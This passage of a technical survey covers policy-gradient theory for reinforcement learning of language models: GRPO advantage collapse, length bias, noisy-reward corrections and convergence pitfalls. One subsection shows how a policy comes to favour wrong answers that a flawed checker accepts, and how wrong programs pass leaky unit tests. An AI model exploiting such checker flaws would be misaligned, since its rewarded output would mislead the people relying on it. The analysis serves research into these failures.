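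Checking the return directly could catch an update that makes the policy worse. In *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare each batch's average reward with that of recent batches, then reinforce the previous update if the average has risen and push against it if the average has fallen. They report consistent gains on mathematics, code and tool use. However, the check is coarse because a single update usually changes the average by less than its standard error, which is 1.6 percentage points for 1,024 independent responses with a 50% success rate.

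### Groups with identical rewards

If all the responses in a group pass or all fail, every advantage is zero. For a group of G responses that each pass independently with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. With G = 8, that is 0.8% at p = 0.5 and 92% at p = 0.01. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of Big-Math groups would be wasted this way at G = 8 and 17% at G = 64. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured rates of 28 to 45% in training runs with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

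Groups whose rewards are all equal waste computing time, but they do not bias the update if the algorithm keeps them, because the average that equals (G−1)/G times the gradient includes their zeros. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and draws other prompts until the batch is full. This divides the expected update by the overall share of groups with unequal rewards, which is the same factor for every prompt.

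Sampling the same prompt again until its group is mixed, by contrast, multiplies the update by about 13 at p = 0.01 and by 1.01 at p = 0.5. In the two-prompt example, the average update then becomes negative even without dividing by the standard deviation. The average reward of the mixed groups also becomes a biased estimate of p, equal to 0.13 when p = 0.01. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses this error in the advantages and shows that standard-deviation normalisation does not remove it.

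He and colleagues instead add made-up rewards to the group when calculating the mean and standard deviation. If all the real responses failed, the added rewards are positive, so every real response gets a negative advantage. If all passed, the added rewards are lower, so every real response gets a positive advantage. He and colleagues acknowledge that this adds bias. On average, though, the extra update for a prompt points along ∇p, because lowering the probability of wrong responses raises that of correct ones. The bias therefore mainly affects how much weight each prompt gets. For a prompt that the model essentially never solves, ∇p is close to zero, and the extra update is almost all noise. He and colleagues report accuracy gains of 4 to 6 percentage points over GRPO.

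### Dividing by response length

*What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that dividing by length gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This can make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose a softmax policy chooses a correct answer of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.2, a wrong answer of 100 tokens with probability 0.4, and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.4. The advantages are 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. Dividing by length in thousands of tokens changes them to 0.8, −2 and −0.2, and their average under the policy is −0.72. The long wrong answer is now above this average, so the update raises its probability, although the true gradient would lower it.

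This update generally has no objective. If |y| is the length of response y, the expected update for a prompt is proportional to

∇E[r/|y|] − p·∇E[1/|y|].

The first term is a gradient, but the second generally is not, because p changes with θ. Subtracting a baseline did not change the expected value of the estimate when the scores had mean zero, but scores divided by length do not have mean zero.

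There is still a good reason to take shorter steps when responses are long. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, study how the success rate on one prompt changes with each step, and prove convergence if the step is small compared with the difference between the mean scores of correct and incorrect responses, measured along the update. They also construct a problem in which every update points in a helpful direction, yet steps that are too long drive the success rate to zero. A response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so the safe step size shrinks with length. Dividing each response's term by its length protects against steps that are too long, but so does dividing every term by the same maximum length, which leaves the responses' relative weights unchanged.

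### Nonlinear functions of batch averages

The bias of the sample standard deviation is an example of plug-in bias, the error that comes from applying a nonlinear function to an estimate. Suppose the aim is to maximise f(J), where f is a concave function that expresses, say, aversion to risk. The gradient is f′(J)∇J, but the algorithm has only an estimate Ĵ from B trajectories. Even if Ĵ is unbiased, f′(Ĵ) is usually a biased estimate of f′(J), because the average of a nonlinear function differs from the function of the average.

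If f(J) = J − J³/3 and the reward is pass-or-fail with p = 0.5, the correct factor is f′(J) = 1 − J² = 0.75. The estimate 1 − Ĵ² from B samples averages 0.75 − 0.25/B, which is 0.719 for eight samples. The bias here shrinks like 1/B, but if f′ has a kink at the true return, it shrinks only like 1/√B. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) prove the first rate for smooth derivatives and the second for derivatives that are only Lipschitz, in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

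The method for the Lipschitz case uses multi-level Monte Carlo, which achieves the small bias of a large batch with much less computation on average.

1. Draw a level Q, which equals q with probability 2^(−q).
2. If 2^Q is above a limit B_max, use one trajectory and return f′(Ĵ_1), where the subscript is the number of trajectories averaged.
3. Otherwise, sample 2^Q trajectories and return f′(Ĵ_1) + 2^Q·[f′(Ĵ_{2^Q}) − f′(Ĵ_{2^(Q−1)})], using the first half of the sample for the last term.

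The factor 2^Q cancels the probability of drawing that level, so the differences telescope in expectation. If B_max is a power of 2, this leaves the average of f′(Ĵ) for a batch of B_max trajectories. With a limit of 1,024 in the example, the bias is −0.00024, but the method uses only about 10 trajectories on average. The variance grows roughly like the logarithm of B_max. Combined with natural policy gradient, the method finds a policy within ε of optimal using about ε⁻² samples, compared with ε⁻⁴ for earlier methods. Ordinary batches achieve the same rate if f is smooth enough for the bias to shrink like 1/B.

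The gradients of some nonlinear objectives can be estimated without bias from a group of responses. If each response is correct with probability p, the probability that at least one of K is correct is 1 − (1−p)^K, a polynomial in p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives an unbiased estimate of its gradient from a group of at least K responses. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the usual leave-one-out average baseline becomes biased when each response's score depends on the whole group. To compute the baseline for a response, it therefore recomputes the other scores with that response left out.

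Removing plug-in bias from GRPO would not necessarily help. The update would move closer to the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), which in the two-prompt example means going from +0.54 with groups of 8 towards −0.51.

### Random errors in the reward

All the estimators so far assume that the reward is right. In practice an answer checker may reject a correct fraction because of its format, and a language model acting as judge may accept a persuasive wrong answer. Suppose the checker passes a wrong response with probability ρ⁺ and fails a correct one with probability ρ⁻, at random and at the same rates for every prompt. The expected reward is then

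ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p.

Differentiation removes the constant ρ⁺, so random flips multiply the gradient by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that these errors mainly slow learning as long as the factor is positive. At zero there is no systematic progress, and below zero training favours wrong answers.

The slowdown can be severe on hard prompts. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, the gradient shrinks to 70% of its value under correct rewards at every p. Reaching the same signal-to-noise ratio as with correct rewards takes about twice as many samples at p = 0.5, but roughly 20 times as many at p = 0.01, because 93% of the passing responses there are wrong.

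If the error rates differ between prompts, the flips also change the objective. In the two-prompt example, factors of 0.2 on the first prompt and 1 on the second give an average update of (0.2 − 0.3)/2 = −0.05.

Random reward flips also change the final policy if training penalises moving away from the starting model. GRPO often subtracts a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy differs from the starting model. The flips shrink the reward signal but not the penalty. For a fully flexible policy that starts with a success rate of p = 0.1, with β = 0.2 and no standard-deviation normalisation, the optimum under this penalty has a success rate of 94% with correct rewards and 58% if flips halve the signal.

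### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, estimate the two error rates on a set of labelled answers and replace each observed reward r̃ with

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

The expected value of the corrected reward is the true reward. The correction was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives accuracy in percent. With correct rewards, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.33% accuracy and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.69%.

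| Model | Source of errors | ρ⁺, ρ⁻ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Simulated flips | 0.1, 0.2 | 69.40 | 71.17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Simulated flips | 0.4, 0.5 | 48.38 | 56.34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Simulated flips | 0.1, 0.2 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Simulated flips | 0.4, 0.5 | 34.98 | 38.53 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-based reward model | 0.216, 0.324 | 72.61 | 74.88 |
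| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath reward model | 0.020, 0.392 | 70.90 | 73.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-based reward model | 0.216, 0.324 | 63.98 | 68.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath reward model | 0.020, 0.392 | 52.52 | 59.21 |

Accuracy rose in every case. But once the algorithm subtracts the group mean, the correction only divides every advantage by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. This has the same effect as a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty, and it does not identify which rewards are wrong. At error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, it multiplies both signal and noise by 10. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, since the corrected Llama model beat the one trained on correct rewards by 5 points. The expected updates in those two runs follow the same rule, so the lead must come from the extra noise or from chance.

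This correction has no effect with standard-deviation normalisation, because dividing by the standard deviation of r̂ cancels the rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore subtract the variance that the flips add and divide by an estimate of the clean standard deviation. For Qwen3-0.6B, this raised accuracy from 76.47 to 79.12 with one reward model and from 72.37 to 75.18 with the other. They also tried correcting the rewards without adjusting the standard deviation, which should be equivalent to no correction. This gave 72.82 and 73.13. The first result is 3.65 points below the uncorrected run, so variation between runs may be as large as many of the reported gains. On a programming benchmark, Dr. GRPO's accuracy rose from 9.01 to 10.50 for one model and from 8.55 to 8.68 for the other.

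Correcting the standard deviation for reward errors also restores the extra weight that normalisation gives to prompts with success rates near 0 or 1. In the two-prompt example with large groups, a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2 change the normalised update from −0.51 to +0.36, because false positives triple the standard deviation at p = 0.01. A perfect correction returns the update to −0.51.

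### Errors that depend on the response

A reward model usually gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors are not random flips. Its scores define a proxy reward with expected value J̃(θ). The expected update is ∇J̃, so the convergence theorems apply to J̃. Ascent therefore approaches a stationary point of J̃, where the gradient of the true expected reward may not be zero.

For example, suppose a softmax policy gives a correct answer with probability 0.1, a wrong answer that the checker always accepts with probability 0.3, and other wrong answers with probability 0.6. The checker gives the first two a reward of 1. With exact gradients and very small steps, the true success rate rises from 10% to about 12.5% and then falls towards zero, while the proxy reward rises throughout. By the time the checker accepts 97% of responses, only 6% are correct. Although both answers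 earn the same reward, the gradient for each is proportional to its probability, so the policy increasingly favours the more common one.

Knowing ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ does not help here, because those rates don't show which wrong answers pass. Tracking the average reward does not help either if the same checker supplies the rewards. In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that systematic errors can delay training, stop it at a lower level or make it collapse, depending on which responses the checker misjudges.

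Such errors occur in ordinary training data. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies unit tests from a widely used programming benchmark and finds wrong programs that pass them. These programs look like honest attempts, not tricks, and they pass because the tests don't cover the cases in which they fail. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers wrong reference answers a more persistent problem than faulty checkers, which engineers can often repair. Even a perfect checker rewards the model for reproducing a mistake in the reference answer.

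## Stationary points that are poor policies

Even with a perfect checker and an unbiased estimator, the convergence theorems guarantee only a small gradient, which a bad policy can also have. On the two-action bandit, where J = p and the true gradient is p(1−p), a constant bias of −0.1 makes noiseless ascent converge to p ≈ 0.887 if it starts above p ≈ 0.113, and drift towards p = 0 if it starts below.

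The first run ends with a squared gradient of 0.01, equal to the error floor. In the second run, the gradient goes to zero as the policy approaches the worst possible one. The stationarity guarantee therefore holds for both runs, and by a wider margin for the second.

A smaller bias shrinks the region from which ascent moves in the wrong direction. A small bias of −β reverses ascent wherever p is below about β, so a run that starts at p = 0.001 moves in the right direction only if β is less than about 0.001.

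### Softmax plateaus

Ascent is slow where J is nearly flat, even without bias. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the bandit policy takes about 110 steps to get from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5, and about 1,000 steps from p = 0.001. The gradient is small at these starting points because the policy rarely picks the better action.

For a softmax policy with one state and any number of actions, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, quote an inequality that makes this precise:

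‖∇J‖ ≥ π(a*) · (J* − J),

where a* is the best action. On the bandit the two sides are equal. A gradient of length ε therefore limits the return gap only to ε/π(a*), which is no limit at all when π(a*) is below ε. With exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap after t steps is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the smallest probability that a* has during the run. From a uniform start over K actions, c is at least 1/K, so with ten actions 50,000 steps are enough for a gap of 0.01.

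With many states, c can become extraordinarily small. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with at most three actions per state. The gradients are exact, the policy starts uniform, and every state is equally likely as a starting state. For γ above 0.96 and small enough steps, ascent still needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

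steps to bring the average return gap down to 0.07. Here |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent of |S| itself grows exponentially with the horizon 1/(1−γ).

The states form a chain. In each main state, the optimal action leads to states earlier in the chain and is worth nearly 1, but only after the policy has learned how to act in those earlier states. The other two actions give about 0.5 almost immediately. Until the policy has learned the earlier states, the optimal action is worth less than the other two, so the exact gradient lowers its probability. By the time the policy has learned them, this probability is so low that raising it again takes longer than learning all the earlier states did.

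Li and colleagues prove that the time for each state is at least of the order of the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places earlier. If the first state takes 1,000 steps, the state ten places later takes at least about 10²³ steps, ignoring constants.

This is a deliberately constructed worst case. The theorem requires the number of states to be at least a constant times (1−γ)⁻⁶, which at γ = 0.99 is 10¹² times that constant. The result is compatible with a theorem of Agarwal and colleagues, who prove that softmax ascent with exact gradients and small enough steps converges to the optimal return when every state can be a starting state. That convergence can take far too long. The average squared gradient over T steps is at most 2F/(ηT), so a run on a long plateau meets any practical target for the gradient while its return is still poor.

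Natural policy gradient avoids these plateaus by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the matrix E[ψψᵀ], where ψ is the score. For a softmax table, this cancels the factor π(a|s) that makes the gradient for a rare action small. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, natural policy gradient comes within ε of the optimal return in at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) iterations for any number of states. For rewards between 0 and 1, that is about 290,000 iterations at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.07. Sampling changes this comparison, as a later example shows.

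### Escaping saddles

The small network from earlier, which picks the better action with probability σ(vw), has a saddle at v = w = 0, where the return J is 1/2. J rises along the direction v = w and falls along v = −w. Let u = (v+w)/√2 be the distance along the rising direction. Near the saddle the gradient along u is u/4, so exact ascent multiplies u by 1 + η/4 at each step, and u stays at zero if it starts there.

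Any noise in u moves it away from the stationary point, because each random displacement grows exponentially. With η = 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, u typically reaches a distance of 1 after about 125 steps. Cutting the noise tenfold adds only about 90 steps.

REINFORCE does not provide such noise here. Its score is a multiple of (w, v), so every estimate at the saddle is exactly zero, regardless of the reward. To leave the saddle, ascent that starts there needs the artificial noise that Mu and Klabjan suggest.

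A constant bias b along u moves the resting point to u = −4b but leaves it unstable. A bias that depends on θ can be worse. Suppose it points towards the saddle with length |u|/2, capped at ζ. The expected step then points towards the saddle whenever |u| is below 4ζ, so u can escape only if noise carries it across this region.

With ζ = 0.1 and the same step size and noise, u typically fluctuates by about 0.045, while the edge of the region is at 0.4. By a standard escape-time formula, u would take tens of billions of steps to leave. With ζ = 0.01, the edge is at 0.04, and noise carries u across it quickly. Reducing the step size η alone makes the problem worse, because the fluctuations shrink like √η while the region stays the same size, so the bias has to shrink too. Mu and Klabjan require the bias to be of order η, which is more than enough in this example.

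Their rate of ε⁻⁶·⁵ for reaching an ε-second-order stationary point comes from three quantities:

- The step size must be of order ε², so that noise does not hide a gradient of length ε.
- Each step with a large gradient, and each escape from a saddle, raises J by an amount of order η². Bounded returns allow at most about 1/η² such gains.
- An escape takes about 1/(ηω) steps, up to logarithms, where ω is the upward curvature. The target tolerates curvature of order √ε, so ω can be that small.

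The product is 1/(η³ω), or ε⁻⁶ · ε⁻⁰·⁵.

Rates with unbiased estimates can be slower or faster, depending on the algorithm and the proof. Zhang and colleagues combine their random-horizon estimates with occasional larger steps and need about ε⁻⁹ iterations. In *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points*, Yang, Zheng and Pan (2020) assume the estimates are unbiased and need about ε⁻⁴·⁵. They divide the parameter space into points with large gradients, saddles and neighbourhoods of local maxima, and prove an improvement for each, much as Mu and Klabjan do.

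*Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points for Policy Optimization* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2023) achieves a sample complexity of about ε⁻³ by also using Hessian-vector products, which let the algorithm reduce variance without importance weights.

| Result | Gradient estimates | Rate, up to logarithms | Cost of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Unbiased, random horizons | ε⁻⁹ | 512 times |
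| Mu and Klabjan | Biased, with bias of order η | ε⁻⁶·⁵ | 91 times |
| Yang and colleagues | Assumed unbiased | ε⁻⁴·⁵ | 23 times |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Unbiased, with second-order information | ε⁻³ | 8 times |

The biased method has a better rate than that of Zhang and colleagues, but this doesn't mean that bias helps. All four rates are upper bounds, so part of the difference may come from the proofs.

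The computation needed to keep the bias small depends on where the bias comes from. If it comes from truncating trajectories, their length only has to grow like log(1/ε). If it comes from a critic, the critic's error has to be of order ε². Mu and Klabjan's actor-critic method achieves this by training the critic for about ε⁻⁸ steps before each of its ε⁻⁶·⁵ policy updates. That makes about ε⁻¹⁴·⁵ critic steps in total, so halving ε multiplies the work by about 23,000. Mu and Klabjan leave to future work the case where the critic has a permanent approximation error, which is normal in practice.

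### Flat in every direction

Escaping saddle points does not help where both the gradient and the curvature of J are negligible. Agarwal and colleagues show this with a chain of H + 2 states that has a reward only at the far end. The parameters are the action probabilities, and one of the four actions in each state moves forward. With H = 1,000 and γ = 1000/1001, the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives both have norms below 10⁻¹¹⁹ at any policy that gives every action a positive probability and picks the forward action less than a quarter of the time in each state. The return of any such policy is at least 125 below the optimum.

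Such a policy passes any practical test for second-order stationarity. Sampled gradients would be zero too, since no trajectory in any feasible batch would reach the reward. Starting some episodes further along the chain would help here, but the example of Li and colleagues shows that progress with softmax can still be slow when the starting distribution covers every state.

### Starting near a good maximum

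A run that starts near a good policy needs only a weaker guarantee. In *Score-Aware Policy-Gradient and Performance Guarantees using Local Lyapunov Stability*, Comte, Jonckheere and colleagues (2023) study systems such as queues, where some policies let the queue grow without limit. Their gradient estimates are biased because the process never restarts between updates. They assume that J curves downward in every direction leading away from the set of maxima, and that the system is stable for policies near a maximum.

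With suitable step sizes and batch lengths, a run that enters a small enough neighbourhood of a maximum converges to the maximal return, except with a probability of at most order α²/ℓ, where α sets the initial step size and ℓ the initial batch length. This failure probability does not go to zero as the run continues, because a few unlucky early updates can push θ out of the neighbourhood.

Comte and colleagues show that the failure probability is nearly unavoidable for some objectives. They also note that a deterministic optimal policy may correspond to infinite θ, as on the bandit, so they add a small relative-entropy penalty to keep the maximum at a finite θ.

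### When a small gradient implies a good return

For some problems, every point with a small gradient also has a nearly optimal return. The strongest common condition of this kind is the earlier gradient domination condition, ‖∇J‖² ≥ 2μ(J* − J) with μ > 0, also known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Combining it with the ascent inequality, Ajalloeian and Stich bound the expected return gap D_T of the last iterate:

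D_T ≤ (1 − ημ(1−m))^T F + ηLσ²/(2μ(1−m)) + ζ²/(2μ(1−m)).

The last term is an error floor on the return, half as large as the one from the biased ABC theorem after converting the constants. The floor is tight, because if J = −μθ²/2 and the bias is a constant ζ, noiseless ascent stops at θ = ζ/μ, where the return is ζ²/(2μ) below its maximum. A bias of 0.1 therefore lowers the final return by 0.005 when μ = 1 and by 0.5 when μ = 0.01.

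The PL condition fails on the plain bandit, and at both ends. The squared gradient divided by the gap is p²(1−p), which goes to zero as p approaches either 0 or 1. Weak gradient domination uses the gradient's length instead of its square, and allows a residual error ε′:

ε′ + ‖∇J(θ)‖ ≥ 2√μ(J* − J(θ)).

On the bandit the gradient divided by the gap is p, so this version causes trouble only near the worst policy. Combining it with the averaged bound on the squared gradient gives a floor on the average return gap of

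(ε′ + ζ/√(1−m))/(2√μ).

Halving the additive bias now halves its contribution to the floor. Under the PL condition, it would divide the contribution by four.

Yuan and colleagues apply weak gradient domination to Fisher-non-degenerate policies, for which the smallest eigenvalue of E[ψψᵀ] is at least some μ_F > 0 at every θ. The reasoning has three steps. First, the return gap equals 1/(1−γ) times the average advantage of the optimal policy's actions, with advantages measured under the current policy. Second, a linear combination of scores approximates these advantages, with a mean squared error of at most ε_bias over the states and actions of the optimal policy. Third, the coefficients of that combination are (1−γ) times the natural gradient, whose length is at most ‖∇J‖/μ_F. The result is

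J* − J ≤ √ε_bias/(1−γ) + (G/μ_F)‖∇J‖,

where G² again bounds the mean squared length of the score. The first term comes from the limits of the policy class and remains even with exact gradients. At γ = 0.99, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 in the advantages already permits a return gap of 1. If ε_bias is zero, Yuan and colleagues need about ε⁻³ samples for a policy within ε of optimal.

For Gaussian policies of fixed width σ, E[ψψᵀ] equals E[φφᵀ]/σ², where φ is the vector of state features, so they can meet the condition only if every policy visits states whose features cover all directions. Tabular softmax policies always fail it, because adding the same number to all the parameters of one state leaves the policy unchanged, which makes E[ψψᵀ] singular. The table lists the policy classes for which the sources prove some link between gradient and return.

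| Policy class | Link | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear controller with quadratic cost | PL condition | Large steps can reach unstable controllers |
| Softmax table with an entropy bonus | PL condition for the return plus bonus | μ depends on how small the probabilities become |
| Separate probability for each state and action, with projected steps | Gradient domination | Starting states must cover those the optimal policy visits |
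| Fisher-non-degenerate policies | Weak gradient domination | Residual error from the policy class |
| Plain softmax table | Weak gradient domination with a factor that depends on θ | The factor can become extremely small |

### Keeping every action alive

A penalty on small probabilities can remove the plateaus of a softmax table. Agarwal and colleagues add a log barrier to the return,

(λ/(|S||A|)) · Σ_{s,a} log π_θ(a|s),

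which goes to minus infinity as any probability approaches zero. If an action is better than the policy's average in state s, the gradient for its parameter is at least (λ/|S|)(1/|A| − π(a|s)). A total gradient no longer than λ/(2|S||A|) therefore implies that the action has a probability of at least 1/(2|A|). Rare good actions can no longer hide behind a small gradient, and the return gap is at most 2λD/(1−γ), where D measures how poorly the starting distribution covers the optimal policy's states.

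The barrier also repairs the bandit with a bias of −0.1. With λ = 0.25, the expected step becomes

p(1−p) + 0.125(1−2p) − 0.1,

which is positive for every p below about 0.782. Ascent now reaches p = 0.782 from any starting point. The price is a lower resting point than 0.887, and even without bias the barrier would stop ascent at p ≈ 0.89. Weaker barriers don't always work: here λ must be at least 0.2 to outweigh the bias near p = 0.

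The entropy bonus, which engineers use more often, has a gradient that vanishes as p goes to zero, so it cannot outweigh a constant bias there. With a bonus of 0.25 times the entropy, ascent still fails from starting points below about p = 0.064, compared with p = 0.113 without the bonus.

The conditions in the theory for the barrier are hard to meet in large problems. The error floor on the gradient must be below λ/(2|S||A|), and the barrier is a sum over every state and action, which is impossible to compute for a language model. With sampled gradients, Yuan and colleagues' guarantee requires about ε⁻⁶ samples to reduce the average return gap to ε.

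### Committing to a wrong action

Natural policy gradient crosses plateaus quickly when gradients are exact, but sampling can make it fail permanently. Mei and colleagues analyse a sampled version in a problem with one state. Each update adds ηr(a)/π(a) to the parameter of the sampled action and leaves the others unchanged. On average, each action's parameter changes by ηr(a), which equals the exact natural gradient step, so the update is unbiased.

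Suppose the better action gives a reward of 1 and the worse one 0.5, with η = 1 and an even start. If the algorithm happens to sample the worse action first, that action's probability rises to 73%. A second such sample raises it to 84%, and a third to 91%. The probability of sampling the worse action at every step forever is

0.5 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 × … ≈ 0.24.

In about a quarter of runs, the algorithm never tries the better action. With η = 0.1 the fraction is about seven in a million, but it is never zero. In these runs the policy becomes nearly deterministic, and the true gradient there is close to zero.

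Plain softmax ascent avoids this trap because its steps shrink as the policy approaches a deterministic one. If it samples only the worse action, the probability of the better one falls roughly like 1/t. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so with probability 1 the algorithm eventually tries the better action again. Mei and colleagues call the exponent of this decay the committal rate. They prove that an algorithm can reach the optimal policy with probability 1 only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every suboptimal action. The rate is exactly 1 for plain softmax ascent and infinite for natural policy gradient.

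Dividing each sampled plain gradient by its length also gives an infinite rate, and this update is biased too. With exact gradients, both accelerated methods converge exponentially fast, while plain ascent takes on the order of 1/ε steps.

Natural policy gradient can converge to the optimal policy with probability 1 even though its variance grows without limit, so variance alone does not explain the failure. This happens when the baseline lies between the best reward and the second best, because every sample of a worse action then lowers that action's probability. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing the rewards in advance.

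Mei and colleagues prove that, without information of this kind, any algorithm in a broad class either reaches the optimum with probability 1 at a rate no better than 1/t, or converges faster but sometimes to the wrong action. One remedy is to run several copies and keep the best. If each of five copies fails independently with probability 1/3, all five fail in about 0.4% of cases.

These results assume that rewards have no noise, and the main analysis covers a single state. Mei and colleagues suggest that the results explain why PPO and similar methods depend so much on the random seed, but the theory does not cover PPO's restrictions on each update. The failure also requires the policy being trained to collect its own data. In Hamza and Chen's 2026 method, a separate fixed policy collects the data, so the actor's early mistakes do not keep better actions out of its training data.

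Two results from 2026 on training language models may involve the same failure. Suk and Duan constructed an example in which steps that are too long cause collapse, and Huang, Xu and Li observed late drops in accuracy. Neither paper measured a committal rate, so the connection is a conjecture.
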